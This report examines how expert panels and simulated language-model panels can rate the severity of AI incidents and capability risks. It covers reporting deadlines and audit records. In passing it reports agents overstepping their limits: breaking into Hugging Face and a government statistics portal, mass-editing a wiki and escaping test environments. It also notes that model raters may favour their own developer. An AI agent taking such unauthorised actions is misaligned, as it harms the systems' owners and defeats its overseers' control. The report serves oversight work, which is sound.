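SaferAI hopes to record predictions for cyber uplift studies before the results come in, and suggests comparing its forecasts with attack statistics. One of its models predicts a substantial increase in a common kind of ransomware attack, in which criminals both lock and steal data, once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. Murray and colleagues think the increase should be large enough for security firms to notice. It would still be hard to tell how much of the increase a particular level of AI capability had caused, because AI models keep improving while the attacks change.

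## Can language models replace human panellists?

SaferAI's nine experts each made 50 estimates for one ransomware scenario. For its other eight scenarios, the team prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. The evidence so far supports using language models to sort large numbers of incidents and to check a human panel's work, but not to set a rating that decides whether an AI system is released.

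### How a simulated Delphi works

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran a whole Delphi with language models. They prompted the same model as five personas in turn, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and gave each the question and the evidence. Each persona gave an estimate, a plausible range and a written reason. A model also acted as facilitator, and the personas read its summary and revised their answers.

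Repeating SaferAI's pilot this way with GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69. For their cyber report, Murray and colleagues skipped the feedback and revision because early experiments suggested that a second round made little difference. Their simulated experts therefore gave five separate estimates, so the process wasn't really a Delphi.

### Predicting benchmark scores

Lorenz and Fritz tested their panels on three cybersecurity benchmarks with published success rates for AI agents. They hid one score, showed a five-member panel the remaining scores with descriptions of the agents, and asked it to estimate the hidden score. The panels gave only one round of estimates, so this test doesn't cover feedback and revision either.

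For the two frontier models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, predicted scores correlated with actual scores at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean of the other agents. Memory doesn't seem to explain this accuracy, because the models were off by 13 and 19 points when Lorenz and Fritz asked for Cybench scores without showing the other results.

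The ranges were much less reliable, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as confidence intervals, but ranges that miss the true score more than half the time, as they did on at least one benchmark, are little help to a panel estimating how bad things could get.

Predicting benchmark scores only partly tests the ability to estimate real-world risk. One simulated panellist estimated that GPT-4o would score about 30% because it seemed weaker than an agent that scored 38% and stronger than one that scored 22.5%. Nobody can estimate a criminal group's chance of success by placing it between two known scores. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation within each type of task fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two. The models were mostly using what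 they knew about AI products, which is of little help in estimating how many criminals will try an attack or how defenders will respond.

On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent on the list, so the panel had to extrapolate. A laboratory asking about its newest model often needs a panel to do the same.

### Comparison with human experts

Murray and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates for the ransomware scenario with those of their nine experts. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these factors are multiplied together, the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

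The simulated experts' estimates also had less spread than the humans'. The model's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges in its prompt, which partly explains why giving attackers the AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce the expected harm in two of the nine scenarios. The model's written reasons mentioned that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but narrower ranges can lower an average even if the tools have no such effect. If nine attacks in ten cost $1 million and the tenth costs $50 million, the average is $5.9 million. An estimator who overlooks the $50 million attack and puts every attack at $1 million cuts that average by 83%.

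A laboratory can't fix this by scaling up every model's estimates, because Claude Opus 4.1 differed from the experts in the opposite direction when Lorenz and Fritz ran simulated panels on the same scenario. The table gives the median revised estimates for the most capable AI in the study.

| | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
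| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives 12,000 attempts a year for the experts, about 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1. A laboratory couldn't decide which model to believe by reading their reasons, because both models named similar obstacles, such as law enforcement.

How closely a model agrees with experts also depends on which experts it is compared with. In SaferAI's earlier pilot, GPT-5.1 differed from human group A by only 5 percentage points on average. But groups A and B differed by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1 must have differed from group B by more than 11 points.

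### An ambiguous question about ransoms

One gap between the models and the experts came from the wording of a question. Panellists had to estimate the average ransom across all successful attacks. Their briefing sheet gave a payment rate of 30% and an average payment of $550,000 among victims who pay. A panellist could start from $550,000, or from $165,000, the average when victims who pay nothing are included. The human experts started from $550,000, but four of the five simulated experts in each model's panel started from $165,000.

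Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning traces, the text a model produces before its answer. They then reworded the question to make clear that it meant the ransom when a victim pays. GPT-5.1's median first estimate for the least capable AI in the study rose from $180,000 to $575,000, and Opus 4.1's rose from $175,000 to $575,000. The human experts' median was $550,000. With the new wording, GPT-5.1's estimates stayed within 6% of the experts' at every level of AI capability, while Opus 4.1's rose to 1.7 times the experts' at the highest level.

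Rerunning the panel was a good way to find the fault. But the new wording spelled out the interpretation the humans had already chosen, so closer agreement was unsurprising. The models' first interpretation was also reasonable, because the question asked about all successful attacks.

Feedback made the problem worse in the Opus panel. The one simulated expert that had started from $550,000 cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after feedback showed that it was far above the rest. None of the panel's written reasons mentioned the payment rate, so a facilitator without the reasoning traces would probably have missed the problem.

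### Rating incidents for MIT's tracker

Rating past incidents is a different task because the model reads reports of events that have already happened. According to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker covers 1,600 incidents, which is far too many for expert panels to rate.

A 2025 post on the AI Incident Database blog describes a pipeline in which a Claude Sonnet model first summarises the incident reports and lists the harms. A second call to the model rates the severity of each harm using only this structured information, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to mistakes. The pipeline also stores a short reason for each rating. Early spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's.

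MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful but very small test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents on ten types of harm, then discussed their ratings to reach a consensus. Before the discussion, the weighted kappa between the two reviewers was only 0.31. Several of the eight models tested agreed with the consensus at least that well.

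The two reviewers often disagreed, so matching their level of agreement is an easy test. The comparison also favours the models, because MIT compared the reviewers with each other but the models with the consensus, which should contain fewer individual errors. If kappa behaves like a correlation and the consensus like an average, a third reviewer no better than the first two would score about 0.38 against the consensus.

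MIT also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Across five classification tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, at 94%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the least, at 69%. Yet Haiku 4.5 was among the three models that most clearly beat the human figure on severity, so a more consistent model is not necessarily a better match for human judgement. Ten incidents are too few to choose between the models.

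*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in labels for how organisations responded to incidents. Across 300 records, a model agreed with each of two annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. This needn't mean the model was more accurate. If two people depart from the usual answer on different fifths of the cases, they agree with each other 60% of the time. A model that always gives the usual answer agrees with each of them 80% of the time, even if the usual answer is wrong.

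### Five personas, one model

Averaging works best when panellists make different mistakes, and personas from one model mostly make the same ones. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of persona. In the first round, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models fell only to 4.4. If five panellists' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces the typical error by only 8%, compared with 55% if the errors are independent.

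The natural remedy is to use several models, as Khan and Prithula did in *PSI-Delphi* with Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek v3. Mixing models adds variety. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that different models rarely gave similar answers to a security survey, even with the same personas, but their answers were just as rarely similar to those of human experts. Different developers' models can also share a mistake, as most of the GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 panellists did if $165,000 was the wrong starting point.

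Readers can easily mistake a low spread of ratings for well-founded agreement. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle, starting each simulated member from a real participant's first answer. For the 45 groups in which every human had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the simulated groups in the model's chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode. With a disguised version of the puzzle, 99% of the reasoning-mode groups agreed fully, and 74% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

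Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and by disagreement between models, rather than by the final spread. That is sensible, though they also found that the spread within a panel shows where disagreement is greatest but doesn't measure its size.

Simulated debate also predicts human experts' conclusions poorly. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), two copies of GPT-4o each started from one expert's label for a piece of text and debated for up to ten rounds. They reached the experts' consensus 52% of the time, and 48% when the researchers added personas modelled on the experts.

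### When a model rates its own developer

SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its estimator, and the model's Cybench score also helped define the study's level for current AI. The model was in effect estimating how much damage criminals could do with a system like itself. Its estimates were lower than the human experts', but this is weak evidence of favouritism because the prompts described a hypothetical AI, and Opus 4.1, from the same developer, gave higher estimates than the experts for several quantities.

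MIT's tracker has the same potential conflict. As of the June update, it used Claude Sonnet 4 for every incident, including any that involved Claude. Opus 4.6, one of MIT's two strongest candidates to replace Sonnet 4, comes from the same developer.

Human employees also have conflicts of interest, and a model's bias may be easier to test than theirs. A laboratory could submit the same incident file several times under its own name and several times under a competitor's, then compare the ratings. This test would miss bias if the model recognised the system from other details. For a decision about a model's successor, the laboratory should also use another developer's model, although that model could be biased against the successor.

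Language model panels are easy to rerun, so a laboratory could keep changing the prompt until it gets the rating it wants. To guard against this, it should fix the model, prompt and number of runs in advance and report every result.

### Helping a human panel

Many of these problems matter less when people still make the judgement. A laboratory could give the questions to a simulated panel before the human panel meets. If the estimates cluster around two figures, as they did for the ransoms, the question may have two readings. Khan and Prithula ask each model to restate the task and define its key terms before it gives any scores, which might have exposed that ambiguity sooner.

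Models can also help summarise panellists' comments. Saeri and colleagues used them for this in the MIT Delphi and checked the summaries themselves. Panellists also saw the original comments, so they could check the summaries too.

Models can help people choose which incidents to review in a large collection. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models classify 6,639 incidents independently and treated disagreement as a sign that a case was ambiguous. A panel could start with the ambiguous cases, but it should also check a random sample of the cases where the models agree, because the models may all be wrong.

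A language model's answer can serve as a second opinion once panellists have recorded their revised estimates. If the answer includes a fact they overlooked, the facilitator can reopen the question. Showing the answer earlier could anchor the panel, and counting it as an extra vote would give weight to a model whose errors nobody has measured on this kind of question.

Rerunning a simulated panel could also show when to reconvene the human one. Lorenz and Fritz used GPT-5.1 to repeat a study of how melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. When they added observations from after the original study, the model's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. A laboratory could similarly add the results of each new evaluation and call its experts back if the estimate moved sharply.

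*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) goes further and proposes smaller, AI-supported panels of senior experts. That may work where most of the relevant knowledge is published. After a new incident, only a junior engineer may have seen the most important fact, and a model can't supply it unless someone puts it in the file.

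## How long does each format take, and does it fit the reporting deadlines?

A laboratory that discovers an AI incident may have as little as 24 hours to report it, while a careful Delphi survey can take half a year. The published times for these formats come mostly from food safety, medicine and ecology, where organisers have to recruit busy outsiders, so they are probably longer than a panel of employees would need.

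### Where the time goes

The most detailed timetable for Delphi is in the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014), which allows five to ten weeks for each round. Staff take two to three weeks to write and test the questionnaire, experts have two to four weeks to answer it, collecting the answers can add up to two weeks, and the analysis takes about one week. Three rounds and a final week of analysis take 16 to 31 weeks, or about four to seven months, though later rounds may go faster. In *The Delphi Method* (2009), Gordon says that a round can easily take three weeks and that three rounds take at least three to four months, including preparation and analysis.

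Panellists in a Delphi study spend most of the time waiting, since a questionnaire that takes 40 minutes may stay open for a month. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter in an online forecasting textbook, notes that a meeting can produce a forecast in hours or even minutes, which is almost impossible with Delphi. That is true of panels of outside volunteers, but a laboratory that can tell five employees to reply by noon could probably finish a round in a day or two. Real-time Delphi has no separate rounds, so panellists don't have to wait for one to close.

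*A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) cites the protocol's practical guide, which allows two weeks to four months for preparation and then two to six weeks to collect the judgements. The Great Barrier Reef study, which Hemming and colleagues ran by email, fits that range. It took five weeks in all, including two weeks for first estimates, ten days for discussion and six days for revised estimates. Hemming and colleagues say that a two-day workshop could have replaced it. Jiang and colleagues prefer live video sessions, and have found that 15 minutes is generally enough to discuss two quantities.

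People also drop out of slow procedures. In the reef study, 18 of the 76 participants withdrew after the first round, mostly because they had too much other work. If each member of a five-person panel had the same 24% chance of dropping out, all five would finish only about a quarter of the time.

The facts can also change during a slow procedure. Participants in one exercise estimated how many reefs would show bleached coral, and news of widespread bleaching broke while they were still discussing the question. Most of those who revised their estimates raised them, but nobody could separate the effect of the discussion from that of the news.

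The US nuclear study NUREG-1150 shows how large such an exercise can become. According to Lorenz and Fritz, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of parameters for five power plants over several years. Much of that time is due to the number of questions. Hanea and colleagues pass on advice that 20 questions a day is a reasonable load, so 500 questions would take one panel 25 days.

### A budget for five panellists and ten questions

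Suppose a laboratory asks five panellists ten questions about an incident. Preparation is the same for every format. The facilitator works full time for two weeks (EFSA's lower figure) to write and test the questions and assemble the evidence. Each panellist spends two hours on training and reading.

The remaining costs depend on the format:

- A first estimate with a short reason takes 4 minutes per question, or 6 minutes with IDEA's range. A revised estimate takes half as long.
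- Discussion takes 7.5 minutes per question, the rate that Jiang and colleagues report.
- IDEA panellists also do an hour of their own research.
- Delphi has three rounds, and each later round takes 3 minutes per question because panellists have to read the feedback.
- Panellists cost $300 an hour, in line with the "several hundred dollars" that Lorenz and Fritz mention, and the facilitator costs $100.

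The facilitator's hours in the table are guesses that include writing up the result.

| | Minutes per panellist | Facilitator hours | Cost without preparation | Cost with preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open discussion | 75 | 2 | $2,100 | $13,100 |
| Estimation NGT | 135 | 4 | $3,800 | $14,800 |
| IDEA, live | 225 | 8 | $6,400 | $17,400 |
| Delphi, three rounds | 100 | 24 | $4,900 | $15,900 |

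The IDEA figure looks realistic because, apart from the research hour, it allows 16.5 minutes per question, close to the 15 minutes in SaferAI's pilot. If the facilitator's hours doubled, Delphi would take slightly more total time than IDEA, but preparation would still take the most time under every format.

Preparation costs $11,000, which is 63% of the total for IDEA and 84% for open discussion. With equal preparation, IDEA costs a third more than open discussion. A fully prepared IDEA panel costs eight times as much as an improvised meeting, but most of that difference is due to preparation rather than structure. Delphi takes less of each panellist's time than NGT because there is no discussion to attend, but it takes six times as much of the facilitator's time.

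A laboratory can do most of the preparation before an incident by writing the severity scale and rating form, testing them on old incidents and training a standing panel. *Recommended methods for the collection of clinical expert judgment in rare diseases* reports advice to give clinicians at least six weeks' notice if they have to complete training first. No incident panel can wait that long, so outsiders need training and access to confidential files in advance. In medicine, some of the preparation time also goes to ethics approval and public registration of the study, which an internal incident panel may not need.

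### What the rules require

The time limits for reporting an incident differ widely. Most of the limits below come from Fischer and Presta, who surveyed the rules at the end of November 2026.

| Rule | Time limit for the first report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, otherwise 15 days | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | 72 hours | Take effect at the start of 2027 |
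| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary |
| US federal process | "Immediately", with no number of hours | Under development |

The EU code, as published in July 2025, asks for a first report within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Companies that sign the code then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

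No US federal law clearly requires companies to report when an AI agent breaks out of its test environment. But in October the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer reports that a few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the disclosure process. Until that process exists, laboratories can't be sure whether "immediately" leaves time for a meeting.

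The event that starts a reporting deadline matters as much as the number of hours allowed. California's deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident, and the EU code's runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. Neither limits how long an incident can go unnoticed. The Philadelphia police complained that they heard about the false tip from Anthropic's model roughly two months late. Almost all of that delay came before the company detected the tip, so no panel could have met sooner.

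If a reporting deadline ran from the moment the company decides that an event qualifies, it would start only when the panel gave its verdict, so the company could gain time by postponing the panel's meeting. To prevent this, a company could count every deadline from the first internal alert, even where the law allows a later start.

Reporting under the state laws depends on whether an event meets a definition, so a company can report before its panel has decided whether to rate the event a 2 or a 3. But people can disagree about what the definitions cover. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI reported this to the EU's AI Office, although Fischer and Presta say it remains unclear whether the AI Act required it to. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance isn't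 binding.

### Hours, days or months

A laboratory that needs a decision within hours can use private votes, open discussion or NGT. A live IDEA session also fits into a working day if the questions, the form and the panel are ready. But nobody should wait for a panel when the reporting limit is 24 hours, and if someone may be about to die, the person on duty should be allowed to make the report alone.

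Three days are enough for NGT or live IDEA, including a day to collect the logs. A two-round Delphi is also possible in that time if panellists answer each round within a day, but one unavailable panellist could delay the result. Fifteen days are ample for NGT, live IDEA or a quick Delphi among employees. They aren't enough for IDEA by email at the pace of the reef study, in which the discussion alone took ten days.

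A laboratory can take months to set a capability threshold or estimate how much harm a future model could do. That is enough time to run a full Delphi or IDEA process by email, with outside experts in several time zones. Finishing sooner still helps somewhat, because a new model may appear before a seven-month survey about the old one is finished.

### A quick rating first, a careful one later

A laboratory knows too little on the first day after an incident to rate it carefully, but it can't always wait until it knows more. When one of OpenAI's agents breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the company took a month to tell the government, and did so by writing to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its investigation.

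A two-stage procedure avoids this choice between speed and care. In the first stage, which takes about an hour, the facilitator sends the panel one page of known facts. Each panellist answers four questions in private:

1. Does this event meet the legal definition of a reportable incident?
2. Which severity level fits best at the moment?
3. What are the lowest and highest levels that could still turn out to be right?
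4. Which missing fact would be most likely to change your answer?

The facilitator reports the median and the full range, labels both as provisional and tells the investigators which facts are missing. Gordon describes a similar setup for meetings on heated subjects. Each participant used two knobs on a small terminal to enter an estimate and their confidence in it, and a screen showed the spread of the group's answers without names.

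The laboratory also needs a rule for turning the answers to the first question into a decision. Suppose each panellist independently recognises a reportable incident 70% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 20% of the time. If three of the five must say yes, the panel catches 84% of reportable incidents and reports 6% of harmless ones. If only two must say yes, it catches 97% and reports 26%. Requiring only two seems better for a first report, because the company can withdraw a mistaken notice but can't undo a missed deadline. Regulators may disagree if notices about harmless events make the serious ones harder to find.

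A low threshold for reporting won't help if the company would rather not report. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reporting less burdensome. A one-page form that the panel has already filled in would reduce the burden a little, but it wouldn't reduce the fear of a lawsuit.

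In the second stage, the panel rates the incident again using NGT or IDEA. Under the federal guidance, developers should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did and analyse the root cause. This work can supply the new file. When the laboratory issues the first rating, it should set a date for the second, perhaps 30 days later, so that it can't delay the second rating until a convenient moment. If the investigation is unfinished by then, the panel can rate what is known and set another date.

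The follow-up matters because a first notice may not satisfy the regulator. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation.

### Does the first rating anchor the second?

A panel that gives a rating of 3 on the first day may find reasons to give the same rating a month later. Hanea and colleagues report that experts in several IDEA studies were very reluctant to change their first judgements and did so only when they heard good reasons. In the reef study, the typical participant changed only three of 13 best estimates in the second round.

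Some of this is sensible, since people who have learned nothing new have little reason to change their answers. When reef participants did revise a best estimate, they typically got closer to the truth about two thirds of the time. Answers to the bleaching question also suggest that people revise when the facts change, although Hemming and colleagues suspect that the latest headlines influenced them too much. A month of investigation before the second rating should give panellists much better reasons to revise than a ten-day email discussion.

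A company that has given a regulator a rating of 3 has a further reason to keep it, because raising it to 4 would mean admitting that the first notice understated the incident. Reporting a provisional range of 2 to 4 makes a later change less embarrassing.

Even without a first rating, panellists will form an opinion on the first day that anchors their later judgement, perhaps from a manager's message that the incident looks minor. A private vote at least records each panellist's initial opinion, so the facilitator can see who has changed their mind and ask why.

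The best protection against anchoring is to bring in people who haven't seen the first rating. Suppose the panel first estimated the damage at $500,000, and new evidence supports an estimate of $2 million. If all five original panellists move only halfway, they will say $1.25 million. If newcomers replace three of them and go by the evidence alone, the median will be $2 million, though the mean will be $1.7 million. The gap between the newcomers' estimates and those of the two remaining panellists also gives a rough measure of the anchoring.

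A small laboratory may not have three more people who understand the incident. It can still leave the old ratings out of the new file and ask the original panellists to rate the incident again before anyone reminds them of their first ratings. Most will remember their own rating, but they may not remember the median.

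## What record does each format leave for an auditor?

By the time a regulator asks why a panel rated an incident 2, the panellists may have changed jobs or forgotten what they thought. An auditor, meaning anyone outside the panel who checks how it reached its rating, then has to rely on what the panel wrote down.

### Reconstructing a rating

An auditor needs to know:

- the exact question, including the severity scale as the panellists saw it
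- the evidence they received, and what the laboratory held back
- who sat on the panel, who chose them, and what each person stood to gain or lose
- each panellist's first and revised estimates
- the reasons for those estimates and for any changes
- any answers the analyst excluded, and why
- the aggregation rule, and whether the panel chose it before seeing the estimates
- any disagreement that remained at the end

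In the invented case of the altered records, open discussion might leave only the line "Severity 2, backups exist" in the minutes. An auditor couldn't tell that most of the panel had a higher rating in mind before the discussion. The NGT panel's sheets would show the revised ratings of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 beside the first ones, so the auditor could recalculate the median and ask why one person changed their rating.

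In the table, "yes" means the format records the item in writing by design, "notes" means the item survives only if someone writes it down, and "lost" means the format destroys the item or never collects it.

| | Open discussion | Estimation NGT | Delphi | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact question | Notes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence supplied | Notes | Notes | Notes | Notes |
| Panellists' interests | Notes | Notes | Notes | Notes |
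| First estimates | Lost | Yes | Yes | Yes, with ranges |
| Revised estimates | Lost, unless the panel votes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with ranges |
| Reasons | Notes | Notes | Often only for extreme answers | Yes |
| Exclusions | Notes | Notes | Notes | Notes |
| Aggregation rule | Notes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remaining dissent | Lost if silence counts as consent | Yes, as a spread of estimates | Yes, except from people who drop out | Yes, as a spread of estimates |

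Even with a note-taker, an open discussion leaves no record of the panelists' first estimates, because nobody writes them down before the talking starts. NGT does produce written first estimates, but someone should photograph the whiteboard before the facilitator wipes it. A Delphi team loses most of its record if it keeps only each round's median. IDEA leaves the fullest record, though a discussion by phone or video produces no text unless someone takes notes.

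SaferAI's pilot shows how much an IDEA panel can publish. Murray and colleagues printed the exact question and the anonymous table of estimates, listed the experts separately from their answers, and stated the fee ($200 for those who could accept it). They also disclosed that a language model helped write the evidence sheets and that one of the benchmark's creators reviewed them. They explained why they excluded two of the nine experts, but the table covers only the other seven, so an auditor can't check how much the exclusions changed the averages.

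### Standards from nuclear safety and medicine

Roger Cooke, who devised the performance weights described earlier, proposed four conditions that any scientific use of expert judgement should meet. Cooke and Goossens, in *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*, state them as follows:

- **Scrutability:** reviewers can examine all the data and calculations, including the experts' names and estimates, and can reproduce the result.
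- **Empirical control:** analysts test the experts' numbers against known outcomes.
- **Neutrality:** the method of combining estimates encourages experts to say what they really think, and doesn't bias the result.
- **Fairness:** nobody judges the experts before processing their answers.

Open discussion fails the first condition unless someone keeps unusually good notes. Hanea and colleagues call informal methods "simply unscientific" and argue that expert judgements need as much transparency and empirical control as any other data. Giving judgements extra weight because of an expert's rank would violate the fairness condition under any format.

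Severity ratings can't be checked against known correct answers, so they can't meet the condition of empirical control. Cooke and Goossens accept that some panels can't find suitable test questions. They say such a panel should give up on "rational consensus", in which everyone commits to a method before seeing its result and anyone who later rejects the result must show that the method broke one of the conditions. The panel can instead aim for a census, which describes the range of expert opinion, or a political consensus, which gives each interested group its share of the weight.

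An auditor needs to know which of these a panel was aiming for, because the aim can change the number. Cooke and Goossens quote US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance on earthquake risk, which suggests that a panel of five trying to represent the whole expert community might give an outlier a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. Suppose four panellists put the chance of a successful attack at 10% and the fifth says 60%. The mean is 20% with equal weights and 10.5% if the outlier gets 1/100 and the others share the rest, and either figure can be defensible.

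The Commission's 1996 guidance on expert elicitation for radioactive waste, NUREG-1563, covers the record more directly, and documentation is the last of its nine steps. It calls for experts who are willing to be publicly identified with their judgements and to declare possible conflicts of interest. It also calls for an explanation of any revised judgement. An AI laboratory could adopt most of this unchanged, but naming experts publicly would remove the protection that anonymity gives junior staff.

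Medicine has newer checklists for reporting consensus studies. ACCORD (2024) has 35 items and covers several methods, including Delphi and NGT. DELPHISTAR (2024) has 38 and covers Delphi studies in the health and social sciences. Between them, they include items on how the team recruited its panel, what it counted as consensus, what happened in each round and who funded the study. Both are useful templates, but they are designed for readers of journal articles. A team could probably satisfy either by reporting only summary figures for each round, and an auditor couldn't use those to recalculate the median or see who changed their mind.

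### A capability judgement that an outsider checked

The best-documented case is a judgement by Anthropic that METR reviewed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) put the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development at "very low", although the company's tests could no longer settle the matter. Anthropic would have ruled out that the model matched an entry-level researcher if it had scored below 0.6 on one internal set of research tasks, but it scored 0.613. The person who designed the tests had chosen the 0.6 cut-off by judgement.

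The conclusion therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether better tools and supporting software could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none thought so. This was a single survey with private follow-up, so it doesn't match any of the four formats.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how much a reader of the February report couldn't recover:

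- **The exact question.** The survey asked about "modest" improvements to the supporting software, but the report left out that word.
- **The first answers.** Five of the 16 had initially given a different answer. Anthropic disclosed this in a separate document, the model's system card.
- **The revisions.** Anthropic sent direct messages to those five to clarify their answers. One of them never directly answered the question, so the result was really 15 out of 15 plus one unknown.
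- **The strength of opinion.** The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who all thought the chance was 45% would have produced the same result as sixteen who thought it was 1%.
- **The framing.** The survey's opening told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and a table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

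Following up only with people who gave high answers can bias a result even if nobody pressures them. Suppose three people on each side of the 50% line had misread the question. The follow-up would correct the three mistakes that overstated the model's ability and leave the three that understated it. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it received only summaries of the conversations.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A rating can therefore be right even if its record doesn't support it, so an auditor should judge the rating and the record separately.

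The review also improved the record. METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result and add the missing word, so it wrote a second version of its review to match those changes. METR (2026) published both versions, with an appendix explaining the differences. A laboratory that revises a severity rating could likewise keep the old page and explain what changed.

Anthropic's report also records some disagreement. The company wrote that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood" of automated research causing great harm. An auditor would want the individual estimates, since a split between 1% and 2% matters much less than one between 1% and 40%.

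Six months later Anthropic raised a different rating, for misalignment in high-stakes situations, from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the August document, the company's argument by itself supported "very low", but the company chose the higher level because it had become less certain. It is good practice to record both the level the argument supports and the reason for departing from it, and a panel could do this whenever its final rating differs from the median.

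### Incident judgements leave thinner records

Outsiders have less information when they check incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* sorts cases into four tiers by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. METR warns that companies often publish very little about an incident, which makes it harder to grade.

For a time, it was unclear whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's first reply to Rep. Casar's office did not address the question. In a follow-up letter, the office asked again whether anyone had collected the logs and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. Without such logs, a panel has to rate what an agent did from other evidence, and its record should list the missing logs as well as the evidence it used.

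A decision not to report an incident also needs a record. In 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a German-language coding wiki and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that it didn't disclose the event because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". The event may have been similar, but that is also a judgement, and an auditor would need to know who made it, which earlier cases they compared the event with, and whether they looked at the behaviour, the harm or both.

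A record should also give separate dates for the event, its discovery and the rating, so that an auditor can tell slow detection from slow judgement. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI labelled two further incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

The MIT Delphi left a fuller record. Its data are public, and Saeri and colleagues named every panellist who agreed to be named. But they disclosed the panel's interests only in general terms, writing that some panellists "may hold positions in organizations with commercial or policy interests". Readers therefore can't tell whether people from AI companies gave lower ratings than the rest. A panel could publish each anonymous rating with a broad label such as "developer", "government" or "university", as long as several panellists share each label.

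### What a record costs

The direct cost of a fuller record is about 8% on top of the $14,800 for a fully prepared NGT panel. With the earlier budget's five panellists and ten questions, if writing fuller reasons adds three minutes per question, it takes two and a half hours of panellists' time, or $750. A note-taker at $100 an hour who attends the 75-minute discussion and spends three hours writing it up costs another $425. An outside audit takes longer. METR received Anthropic's extra material on 6 March 2026 and delivered its finished reviews on 27 April, just over seven weeks later.

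The bigger drawback may be that people speak differently when they expect an audience. The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. In 1993 its members learned that transcripts of their meetings existed and would be made public after five years. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used software to sort what members said by topic, then compared how newer and longer-serving members changed. Newer members have less established reputations, so the prospect of publication should affect them more.

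It seems to have led newer members to prepare better, covering more topics and drawing more on data when the committee discussed the economy, but also to take less part in the debate over policy. By the study's measure of who influenced later discussion, the benefit of better preparation outweighed the loss of open debate.

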